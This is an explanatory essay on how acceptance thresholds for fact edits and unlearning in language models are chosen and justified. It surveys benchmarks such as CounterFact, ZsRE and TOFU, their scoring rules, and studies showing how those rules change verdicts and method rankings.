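# Who sets acceptance thresholds for surgical edits to deployed AI models, and on what grounds

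## What a surgical edit is and what it means to accept one

A surgical edit is a change to a trained AI model that is meant to alter one behaviour or one piece of knowledge and leave the rest of the model alone. Most research on such edits concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models store what they have learned across billions of numerical weights, and many facts share the same weights, so a change aimed at one fact can disturb others. Before an edited model goes into use, someone has to decide whether the edit worked well enough and did little enough damage. The acceptance threshold is the value on a given measure at which they count the edit as good enough.

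Two of the three main kinds of edit are fact editing and unlearning. Fact editing changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact. A model trained before Mexico's 2024 election will name the wrong president, and *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses the correction to "Claudia Sheinbaum" as its example. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. In one test case from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the model should forget the details of Steve Jobs's illness but still answer questions about who he was.

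Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs, and leaves the weights unchanged. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes a version in which researchers train a second, smaller network to split the activations into separate features. They look for features that are often active on text about biological weapons but rarely on other text, and suppress those features whenever the model runs.

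The obvious alternative to a surgical edit is to retrain the model on corrected data. Lizzo and Heck (2026) write in *Unlearning in LLMs* that even partial retraining costs too much for models with billions or trillions of weights, and that ordinary further training often wipes out unrelated abilities. Developers still face pressure to change models because of data protection law, copyright disputes and biased or toxic output. The law does not specify when a change is good enough. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, but Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that it does not define how to test a trained model for what remains of the erased data.

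### Efficacy, collateral damage and the trade between them

Efficacy is how far an edit achieves the change its makers wanted. Collateral damage is any unintended change to the rest of the model's behaviour. In the Mexican example, a tester checks efficacy by asking the original question and then a reworded one, such as "Who currently leads Mexico?". To check for damage, the tester asks an unrelated question, such as "What is the capital of France?", to which the model should still answer Paris. Researchers call the share of these unrelated answers that stay the same "locality" or "specificity". In unlearning, the forget set is the data the model should lose, and the retain set is the data it should keep.

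Damage is the harder of the two to measure, because an edit should change only a short list of things and leave everything else the model knows intact. Peleg and colleagues made a small Llama model unlearn 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster, then asked it about the space shuttle itself, for instance the year of its first flight. The original model answered 44% of those questions correctly. After four of the six unlearning methods, it answered none correctly. Most of the methods also left the model unable to say which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger".

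Gradient ascent, one of the oldest unlearning methods, shows where the damage comes from. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. This changes weights that other knowledge also depends on, so pushing harder tends to remove more of the target knowledge and damage more of the rest. It is unsettled how firm this trade-off is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) derives it mathematically, but only under three assumptions, one of which the paper describes as strong. Better data can also improve both removal and retention. When Peleg and colleagues gave the GradDiff method more varied training questions, the share of target facts that the model still knew fell from 16% to 4%, and its accuracy on what it should keep rose from 24% to 45%. But after choosing a method and a dataset,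 an editor still has to decide how hard to push.

That choice usually sits in a single number. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, treat fact editing and unlearning as one optimisation problem. In simplified form, the editor looks for new weights θ′ that make this total as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta') + \lambda \, L_{\text{preserve}}(\theta')$$

The first term measures how far the model still is from the wanted behaviour on the items to be changed, and the second measures how far it has drifted on the items to be preserved. Luo and colleagues add a third term, which penalises large changes to the weights. Lambda weights the second term, so the optimiser will accept one more unit of drift only if that reduces the first term by more than lambda units. Whoever picks lambda has therefore made a judgement about acceptable damage before anyone tests the result.

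Luo and colleagues begin with something closer to a threshold. The model must come within one tolerance of the wanted answer on every item to be changed, and it may drift by no more than a second tolerance on every item to be preserved. They then relax both limits into the penalties above, as most of the field does. The relaxed version guarantees neither limit, because the total can still be good when the model drifts far on one question.

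Peleg and colleagues showed how large the judgement is by running a sweep with GradDiff in which they varied only the weight on preservation. The original model knew all the target facts and scored 51.1% on the retain questions.

| Weight on preservation | Target facts still known | Accuracy on retain questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 46.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 4% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 60% | 47.4% |

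The relation is not smooth, as the first row shows. (On three language models, and with a different unlearning method, *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found a more regular pattern, in which a larger lambda kept more general ability and weakened the unlearning.) Still, raising lambda from 2 to 5 adds about two points of retained accuracy and restores more than half of the forgotten facts. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds nearly four points and restores 4% of the facts. The table can't settle whether that second trade-off is a good one, because the answer depends on whether the facts are trivia or somebody's medical record.

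Peleg and colleagues chose the setting of 2. They generally looked for models that scored at least 40% when a judge compared their answers with the original model's, and preferred those that still knew under 4% of the facts. They do not explain either number. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* picks its models by subtracting the average forget score from the average retain score, which gives a point of lost ability the same weight as a point of surviving knowledge. Applied to the four rows above, that method would narrowly favour 1. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) says that theory offers no guidance on setting its damage tolerance, so users have to find a value by trial and search. But a search needs a rule for what counts as best, and choosing that rule still requires a judgement about how much damage to accept.

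### The parts of a threshold

A complete acceptance threshold has five parts: the measure, the test items, the cutoff, the model used for comparison, and what happens if the edit fails. A statement such as "the edit passed at 0.05" includes only the cutoff.

Gulati and Wunder specify all five. They fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 records, of which 200 were the forget set, and tested whether low-compute unlearning methods could remove those 200. They compared each edited model with a retain model, which went through the same training without the forget set. An edited model has to pass every check below, plus a check that the run didn't break down numerically.

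| Measure | Test items | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| How well a score separates deleted records from comparison records (0.5 is chance) | Forget set and records left out of the fine-tuning | Between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Rise in loss on the deleted records | Forget set | At least half the rise seen in the retain model |
| Change in loss on the kept records | Retain set | At most a fifth of that same rise, up or down |
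| Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text | Retain set and held-out text | At most 10% worse than before the edit |

Gulati and Wunder repeat the experiment with different random seeds. A method passes if every run passes and fails if every run fails; mixed results are inconclusive. They tried three methods that need little computation on a dataset and model for which the retain model had scored close to chance, as it should, and none passed in any configuration tested. The first check alone would have accepted models with badly damaged general ability, because a model that predicts everything poorly also stops distinguishing deleted records from new ones.

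Changing the test items can reverse a verdict even when the cutoff stays the same. On another pairing of dataset and model, the retain model, which had never seen the deleted records in fine-tuning, scored 0.257 on the first check, well outside the band. When Gulati and Wunder swapped the comparison records for ones from the same source as the deleted records, the score moved to 0.523. They made the swap after seeing the failure and only on that pairing, but the result still shows that a sound edit can fail a badly built test. A badly built test can also pass an unsound edit. After an edit with a method called RMU, the small Llama model showed knowledge of 4% of the target facts when tested with direct questions about Challenger. The figure rose to 100% when Peleg and colleagues added indirect questions, and questions that gave the answer and asked for the event.

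Many evaluations leave out the comparison model. *Position* (2026), a paper against loose use of the term "machine unlearning", notes that the most common sign of success is that the model no longer produces the right answer. A model that has learned to withhold the answer passes this test, as does one that behaves as if it had never seen the data.

The timing of a cutoff matters as well as its value. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) declared its limits for an image classifier in advance. For one use of its method, these included at least 99% accuracy on retained images and 93.5% on test images. No corrected configuration met them, and in a second use one run passed and two failed. If the limits had been set after the results, it would have been tempting to loosen them.

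### Who measures and who can refuse

Any threshold involves four roles: choosing the measure, choosing the cutoff, taking the measurements, and holding the power to refuse the change. In academic work, one team commonly fills all four.

In *Keel*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) separate making an edit from approving it. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, rewrite the weights of small image-reading models that tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space. A separate program tests each finished edit on 1,000 questions that no editor has seen. The edit passes if it reduces the share of cut-off answers by more than twice the standard error (the expected size of chance variation) and raises accuracy by any amount. The first condition requires solid evidence that the repair worked, but an edit with no real effect on accuracy would meet the second about half the time by chance. Although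 the program is separate from the editor, it applies a test that Fan and colleagues designed.

In research, refusing an edit can lower a method's score, a penalty that a regulator doesn't face for rejecting a product change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a fact editor with a gate that refuses some requests before they change the weights. The method's reliability score is an average over all requests, including refused ones, so refusals can lower the score.

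### Grounds for a cutoff

Other fields have been asking why a threshold should be 10% and not 5% for longer than AI research has. The classic treatment is *Acceptable Risk* (1981), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, which grew out of a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's published abstract of that report lists three ways of deciding: leaving the matter to technical experts, searching history for precedents ("bootstrapping"), and formal analysis. For thresholds on edits, it helps to divide these further, into five grounds.

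The easiest way to justify a threshold is by convention. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) judges whether an edited model is close enough to its comparison model by "a common significance threshold of 0.05". Using a familiar number avoids argument and makes results comparable. But the number comes from another setting, and its familiarity doesn't show how much harm lies on either side of it in the new one.

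A cutoff can also rest on comparison with a baseline, such as the unedited model, a retain model or random guessing. Even the usual success rule in fact editing compares two values, since, as *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) explains, it requires only that the new fact be more probable than the old one. Such a cutoff assumes that the baseline was acceptable. It can also let losses accumulate if the baseline is reset after each edit. If every edit may worsen perplexity by 10% against the previous version, ten edits in a row can make it about 2.6 times as high.

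A threshold can also be derived from a limit on harm. Someone states the most harm they will tolerate and works back to the score that keeps the system below that limit, much as nuclear regulators limit the added risk of a change to a plant. This is the most satisfying ground when it is available, but it needs a trustworthy link between score and harm, which is mostly missing for edited language models. Nobody can say how many people are harmed because a model retains 4% of what it should have forgotten. The limit itself also has to come from one of the other grounds.

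Weighing harms and benefits means accepting an edit if the gain justifies the damage, with no fixed limit on the damage. Lambda is a crude version of this. Someone has to measure a privacy breach and a wrong answer about a space shuttle on the same scale, and the total doesn't show that different people may bear the two losses.

The remaining ground is expert or negotiated judgement. Gulati and Wunder call their 0.45 to 0.55 band an "engineering tolerance" and add that it is not a statistical equivalence test, which would require showing that the difference lies within a margin fixed beforehand. That label is honest, and most papers offer less. But knowing how models work doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much damage other people should accept, and a negotiated figure may reflect who took part in the negotiation.

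Fischhoff and colleagues also argued that people accept a risk only as part of an option. A 10% loss of general ability might be reasonable to accept if the only alternative is a model that keeps leaking private data, but foolish if a simple output filter would stop the leaks just as well.

In a research paper these weaknesses often do little harm, because the cutoff serves mainly to rank methods. A ranking needs the same cutoff for every method, and the order may well stay the same if that cutoff changes. A company releasing a product needs the cutoff itself to be meaningful, because users will be using the edited model, and the alternative may be to leave the old version running. Cutoffs chosen for ranking are easily reused for release decisions. Gulati and Wunder warn against reusing theirs. They write that the principle of checking a test against a model with a known history may apply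 beyond fine-tuning, but that their thresholds do not.

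## Fact editing: when a benchmark counts an edit as a success

Researchers mostly score fact editing on two benchmarks, ZsRE and CounterFact, each a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Editing researchers adapted ZsRE from a question-answering dataset. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact to test the team's own editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The same team therefore chose the method, the measure and the cutoff, and many later papers have kept the cutoff.

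### How ROME changes a fact

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Meng and colleagues first searched for which parts of the stack matter when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the model's representation of the subject, which made the right answer much less likely. They then restored the original activations piece by piece and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect, most of which came from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately.

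ROME treats one such block as a memory that looks up a value for each key. It first computes a key for the subject, by averaging the block's internal activations over several texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value, meaning an output of the block that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". Finally it replaces one weight matrix with a new one, Ŵ, that links the two:

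$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

K and V hold the keys and values that the matrix already stores, and k\* and v\* are the new pair. The condition on the right must be met exactly, while the old memories only have to stay as close to their original values as that condition allows. This step of ROME therefore sets no limit on how much the new fact can disturb them. The condition also covers only one vector in one layer, not the sentence the model goes on to write, so Meng and colleagues still had to test the edited model's answers.

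### The CounterFact scores

CounterFact has 21,919 records, each containing a false statement for the editor to insert. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the test may also include a prompt about the Louvre, which the model should still place in Paris. Meng and colleagues report three main scores, each the percentage of prompts that pass.

| Score | Prompts per record | A prompt passes if |
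|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1 | the new answer is more probable than the old one |
| Paraphrase | 2 | the same holds when the prompt is reworded |
| Neighbourhood | 10 | the old answer is still more probable for a related subject of which it is true |

They combine the three with a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{N}}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any of its parts is low. One version of MEND, an editor that trains a second network to predict weight changes, scored 100% on efficacy and 97.0% on paraphrases, but only 5.5% on neighbours because it spread the new answer to almost every related subject. The plain average of those scores is 67.5, but the harmonic mean is 14.9. The choice of mean can also change which method ranks higher. Ordinary fine-tuning beats a version that caps the change to each weight by 76.1 to 72.7 on the plain average, but loses by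 65.1 to 66.9 on the harmonic mean.

Meng and colleagues explain several of these choices. They used false statements to which the model assigned low probability because earlier benchmarks had often tested changes that were already likely under the model. They checked for damage on related subjects because it is most likely there. ZsRE's unrelated questions barely detect it. The unedited model scored 24.2% on them, and every edited model scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. They used the harmonic mean "to test the generalization–specificity tradeoff". But when they define the scores, they don't justify counting an edit as a success merely because the new answer is more probable than the original, or weighting the three scores equally.

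"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" sets no pass mark for the edited model as a whole. ROME scored 89.2 on GPT-2 XL and the next best method scored 66.9. These scores rank the methods but don't show whether 89.2 is good enough for any purpose. The results table marks some figures as a "clear failure" but gives no cutoff for that label.

Accepting any lead, however small, mattered little for ROME's edits. Meng and colleagues reported that after a ROME edit the new answer led by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases. The margins were much smaller for the neighbourhood score, where the true answer led by an average of only 5.0 points before any edit and 4.2 after ROME, so a small shift in probability can turn a pass into a failure.

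### One edit under three rules

Suppose a researcher edits a model to change its answer for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Next word after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| English | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Italian | 0.02 | 0.31 |
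| All other words together | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Under CounterFact's rule, the edit succeeds because 0.28 is more than 0.24, and it would count equally as a success if English had reached 0.99. Under a rule that the new answer must be the model's top choice, the edit fails because Italian is ahead. It also fails if the model writes freely, picking the most probable word each time, because its text begins with "Italian". Even an edit that made English the top choice could fail when the model writes freely. The model might continue "English, although she grew up speaking French", which few readers would call a successful correction.

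When an answer is longer than one token, researchers using ZsRE usually report the share of its tokens that were the model's top choice. They also use teacher forcing, which means that the model predicts each token from the correct answer so far, whatever it would have written itself. Suppose an edit should change someone's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and each word is one token. If the edited model still begins with "Illinois", the test marks that word wrong and supplies "Massachusetts" before the model predicts the next word. The model then continues with "Institute of Technology" and scores 75%, although on its own it would have named the old employer.

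Results in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* show how much the success rate can depend on the rule used. When an editor called EMMET was applied to Qwen2.5 on a dataset similar to CounterFact, the success rate was 62.6% if the new answer had to be more probable than the old one, but 10.8% if the output had to match the new answer exactly. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3 on CounterFact with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that inserts many facts at once, where the rates were 99.6% and 98.2%. A score based only on the first rule therefore doesn't show how often the output matches the new answer exactly.

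### How later papers inherited the rules

Researchers have tended to use each benchmark with its own scoring rule. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) tested the effect of swapping these rules. They ran four editors on 2,048 CounterFact records, using GPT-J and making 16 edits at a time. Two of the editors leave the weights unchanged: the in-context editor places the new facts in the prompt, and the retrieval editor first looks up the most relevant ones. The other two are MEMIT and LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning.

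| Marking rule | Retrieval | In-context | MEMIT | LoRA | Unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer more probable than the alternative | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.614 |
| Right answer is the top choice, token by token | 0.365 | 0.391 | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.095 |
| Right answer appears in the text the model writes | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.200 |

MEMIT comes first only under the first rule, which is CounterFact's own. Four of MEMIT's five authors also wrote the paper that introduced CounterFact. They published the rule before the method, so this doesn't suggest bad faith, but it shows why it matters who picks the measure. The unedited model already scores 0.614, presumably because the pooled score includes many neighbourhood prompts, which a model can pass without changing. A score of 0.8 therefore represents less progress than it seems to.

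The third rule can count false matches as successes. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the expected answer was Rome. One model wrote about the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome, which the rule counted as a success. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found that longer outputs produced more of these false matches, so whoever picks the output length also affects the score.

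Papers from 2026 still use the inherited scores, with a cutoff based on convention. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, criticise the usual measures of damage but take their measures of success from AlphaEdit, an influential 2025 editor. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*, report that evaluators widely use teacher forcing, and their examples include UltraEdit, a 2026 editor by some of the same authors.

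### The Mirage study

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the reported success depends on how researchers run the test. They compared the usual editing test with one modelled on ordinary question answering, which differs in four design choices.

| Choice | Usual editing test | Question-answering test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question | The question with task instructions before it |
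| How the model writes | Teacher forcing | Each word follows from the model's own earlier words |
| Where the answer ends | At the length of the correct answer | Where the model stops, or at a stop mark such as a full stop |
| Marking | Share of matching tokens | Another language model judges the whole answer |

Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, leaving out MEND on Llama-3-8b because MEND doesn't work with Llama 3. They used ZsRE, CounterFact and a new set called QAEdit, which has 19,249 questions drawn from three existing question-answering datasets. On QAEdit they tested only questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly, as someone correcting a real model would. They made each edit separately on a fresh copy of the model.

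The usual test gave an average success rate of about 96% on QAEdit, while the question-answering test gave 38.9% across the three models and 38.5% for Llama-2-7b-chat. Harder questions explain little of this drop, because the average on ZsRE also fell, from 95.6% to 43.8%.

The order of the methods changed as well. These are the ZsRE results for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Method | Usual test | Question-answering test |
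|---|---|---|
| FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) | 1.000 | 0.562 |
| WISE | 0.999 | 0.139 |
| GRACE | 0.986 | 0.033 |
| MEND | 0.967 | 0.288 |
| ROME | 0.964 | 0.741 |
| MEMIT | 0.950 | 0.685 |

ROME and MEMIT rank last on the usual test but first on the other. WISE and GRACE, which keep edits in added memory modules, rank near the top on the usual test and at the bottom on the other. All six methods score within five points of each other on the usual test, so it is little help in choosing between them.

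Yang and colleagues then varied the choices one at a time, using Llama 3 and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Where the answer ends had the largest effect for several methods. With a bare question and no teacher forcing, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%, and FT-M's from 100% to 20.2%, when the model could write until it stopped by itself. Replacing token matching with a judge made less difference. When the prompt included instructions, it lowered ROME's score from 85.1% to 78.3%.

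Some of these failures are plain errors. One edited model was asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon and wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual test would have cut that off after "April 1st". Other failures are more debatable. One model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. A developer could hide that fault by cutting the output short, and might accept the edit. Gu and colleagues similarly object that the judge may have to read up to 512 tokens when most correct answers have fewer than five, which they think biases the verdict. This test is much closer to normal use, since the model never sees the correct answer in advance, but its 38.5% is not the true success rate of fact editing either.

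### Many edits in a row

A company that keeps a model up to date would make many corrections over time, so Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit corrections to each model, one after another, before testing. Average success fell to about 10%. FT-M averaged 40.5% across the three models, while the other methods averaged less than 3%. In a smaller experiment, they used MEMIT to make 100 corrections in five batches and retested the earlier batches as they went. Success on the first batch started high and then fell quickly, so the new edits were disturbing the old ones.

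Plain fine-tuning thus looks better here than in the original CounterFact results, where it lost to ROME mainly because it changed the answers for neighbouring subjects. It also had the highest success rate of the six methods for single QAEdit corrections on Llama-2-7b-chat, at 61.1% against ROME's 58.5%. But FT-M's 40.5% came with severe damage to other answers. After the 1,000 corrections, its scores on unrelated questions under the question-answering test were 7.2% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 20.4% for Mistral and 0.4% for Llama 3. GRACE scored 100% on unrelated questions but at most 2.2% on the corrections, which is close to not editing at all. Neither result would be acceptable in a product. Which of the two methods looks better depends on whether an evaluation reports only success or only damage.

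In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric account of how the damage spreads. A model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ren and colleagues divide the change that an edit causes in a direction by the normal variation in that direction:

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

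Here c is the size of the change along direction k, n is the number of sample texts, and σ/√n is the normal variation. A change of 0.01 is trivial where activations normally vary by 100, but it is ten times the usual signal where they vary by 0.001. In one late layer of Llama 3.1, the largest σ is more than 100 million times the smallest, so an edit that looks tiny overall can be far larger than the usual signal in the directions that vary least. These distortions can build up over successive edits.

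The argument doesn't establish that the quiet directions carry anything important, and Ren and colleagues say they don't assume it. Their experiments are better evidence of harm. Weight-editing methods consistently damaged the models' core abilities, while a simple retrieval system, which stores new facts as text and looks them up, did better in every condition they tested. Retrieval is therefore a baseline for judging the losses from an edit, although it adds work each time someone asks a question.

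### Measuring what an edit leaves alone

Locality tests usually compare the edited model's answers with a fixed answer key, which assumes that the unedited model's answers matched the key. Liu and colleagues checked this assumption by putting 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama 3 model and having another language model compare its answers with the key. Only about 33% matched. For the other two thirds, the benchmark was testing whether an edit had preserved knowledge the model had not shown before the edit.

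On CounterFact, 51% of the answers agreed with the key. On the other 49% of items, the unedited model still passed the neighbourhood test 81.2% of the time, because it gave the listed answer a higher probability than the one alternative. It may have done so only because the listed answer is a more fluent phrase, whatever the question. A model can therefore score highly on this test even when it hasn't learned the fact.

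Exact matching doesn't solve the problem, because it rejects answers that agree with the answer key but are worded differently. A model that writes "MIT" fails if the key has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". On the ZsRE questions where Llama 3 agreed with the key, its output matched the key's wording exactly only 0.5% of the time.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with its own earlier behaviour. For each unrelated question, they take the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token, before and after the edit. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero if nothing has changed and has no upper limit. The other is easier to read. They list the k most probable tokens before the edit (set A) and after it (set B), and compute the share that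 appears in both:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}$$

If seven of the ten most probable tokens stay on the list after the edit, the overlap is 70%. This measure uses no answer key, so whether the model was originally right no longer affects the score.

To test whether the measures respond to damage, Liu and colleagues varied lambda, the weight on preservation, by a factor of 10,000 in MEMIT. Between the strongest protection and the weakest, the neighbourhood score on CounterFact fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the ten-token overlap fell from 93.7% to 70.8%. On ZsRE the old measure was misleading. At the usual lambda, the token-matching score on unrelated questions was 43.4%, higher than the unedited model's 38.5%, as though the edits had improved the model's other knowledge. Yet the most probable next token had stayed the same for only 43.6% of those questions.

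The new measures have limits, some of which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They use only the first token of the reply, so they miss later errors and can count a harmless change, such as starting with "The", as damage. They also track lambda, but this is not very surprising, since lambda controls a penalty on internal drift and the measures detect drift in the output. Better evidence for the measures is that they rank ten editing methods in a similar order on both datasets. The agreement between rankings averaged 0.82 for the new measures and 0.10 for the old ones, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

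Someone still has to choose both the number of tokens compared (k) and the percentage of overlap required. On ZsRE, at the usual lambda, the overlap was 43.6% for one token and 70.3% for ten, so a rule requiring 70% would reject the edits at k = 1 and accept them at k = 10. A finer scale doesn't justify either choice, because it doesn't show how much harm a changed token does.

### Tests that go beyond repeating the answer

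An edited model can give the right words without handling the fact correctly. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests this by adding "not" to the prompt. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The experiment covered nine editing methods and four datasets, with 2,000 edits each. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. On ZsRE, the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%.

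The paper's conclusion that the methods fail everywhere is too strong. On one of the four datasets, Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 gave the edited answer to negated prompts only about 4% to 8% of the time. The results tables also don't include an unedited model for comparison. Unedited language models sometimes respond as if "not" were absent, so a fair test would measure how often the original model completes a negated sentence with the answer it gives without the negation.

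A second test asks the model to judge the new fact as true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama 3 accepted the new fact in 64.6% of cases and Qwen2.5 in 37.3%, although both had scored above 93% when they only had to produce the answer. These figures exclude items the model called true both before and after the edit. The test is useful for deployed models because users often ask whether a statement is true instead of giving the model a sentence to complete.

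Gu and colleagues gave Llama 3 a multiple-choice test in which it had to choose from memory between the original answer and the new one, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. They compared three recent editing methods on 1,000 ZsRE facts. The first two columns below give the share of facts for which the model produced the new answer, and the last gives the share for which it chose that answer on the multiple-choice test.

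| Editor | Produced, with teacher forcing | Produced, without it | Chosen in the multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit performs well. The other two editors do respectably on the usual test, but when a multiple-choice question shows both the old and new answers, the edited models choose the new one barely more often than the unedited model did. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance" and conclude that the editors have not really changed the model's memory. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because a multiple-choice answer is still only output, and seeing the old answer may help the model recall it. But people do show chatbots competing answers, so an edit that fails under those conditions is weak in practice, whatever has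 happened inside the model.

They then edited the same facts twice more, first to a different false answer and then back to the original target. AlphaEdit's share fell from 79.4% after the first round to 56.8% after the third. Undoing an edit with a second edit may therefore not restore the model. A developer who might need to reverse a correction would do better to keep a copy of the earlier weights.

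### The case for lenient rules

CounterFact's rule needs only the probabilities of two answers, with no human marker or second language model, so a small laboratory can run thousands of tests cheaply. It doesn't penalise a model for choosing "MIT" over the full name. Because many papers have used it, researchers can compare a new method with several years of earlier results.

It also suited Meng and colleagues' original purpose, which was to find where a model stores facts. They compared ROME edits at many different layers and tokens, and edits worked best in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, in line with their earlier tracing experiment. Such a comparison needs a measure that rises and falls with the effect, but it doesn't much matter whether an edit needs a lead of zero or ten points to pass. Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for understanding how models store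 knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training, and warned against using language models as an authoritative source of facts in critical settings.

The defence is weaker when researchers use the same scores to recommend an editor for practical use. Yang and colleagues found that a stricter test also changed how the methods ranked. Someone who chose WISE over ROME for its 99.9% on ZsRE would have picked an editor that succeeded 13.9% of the time in ordinary question answering, compared with 74.1% for ROME.

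## Unlearning private data: the 0.05 cutoff in the TOFU benchmark

Unlike fact-editing benchmarks, which only have a pass rule for each prompt, research on unlearning private data has a cutoff for the edited model as a whole. Several papers count unlearning as successful if a statistical test comparing the edited model with a retain model gives a p-value above 0.05. The test comes from *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024).

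### Two hundred invented authors

Maini and colleagues wanted to simulate a private person who appears in a single web article and asks a developer to remove the information. It is hard to find out how often a real person appears in a model's training data, so the team had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, on topics such as their birthplace, their parents' jobs and their books. They specified many of these details beforehand because, in a trial run without them, GPT-4 had put most birth years in the 1970s and often used the words "echoes" and "whispers" in book titles.

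The TOFU researchers then fine-tuned two language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 questions. An unlearning method has to remove what a model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the fictitious authors, which gives forget sets of 40, 200 and 400 questions. The retain model takes little compute to make, because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated without those authors. The test was motivated by removal requests about ordinary web text, but a developer who receives one has no retain model and can't run the test without the full retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

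The benchmark measures collateral damage with a separate score called model utility. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which come from applying three measures each to the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Maini and colleagues set no minimum for it.

### From truth ratios to forget quality

The test starts from a "truth ratio" for each question in the forget set. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. The tester takes a reworded version of the correct answer (c) and five wrong answers in the same form (w), such as one that says romance, and computes

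$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(c \mid q)^{1/|c|}}$$

P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer to question q, and the exponents correct for the answer's length in tokens. If a model trained on facts about the author assigns the right answer a corrected probability of 0.60 and the wrong ones an average of 0.15, its truth ratio is 0.25. A model that wasn't trained on facts about her might assign 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.90. The ratio uses a reworded version of the right answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

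The tester now has two lists of truth ratios, one from the unlearned model and one from the retain model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares them through their cumulative distributions. F(x) is the share of questions with a ratio of x or less, and the test looks for the value of x at which the two shares differ most:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - F_{\text{retain}}(x) \right|$$

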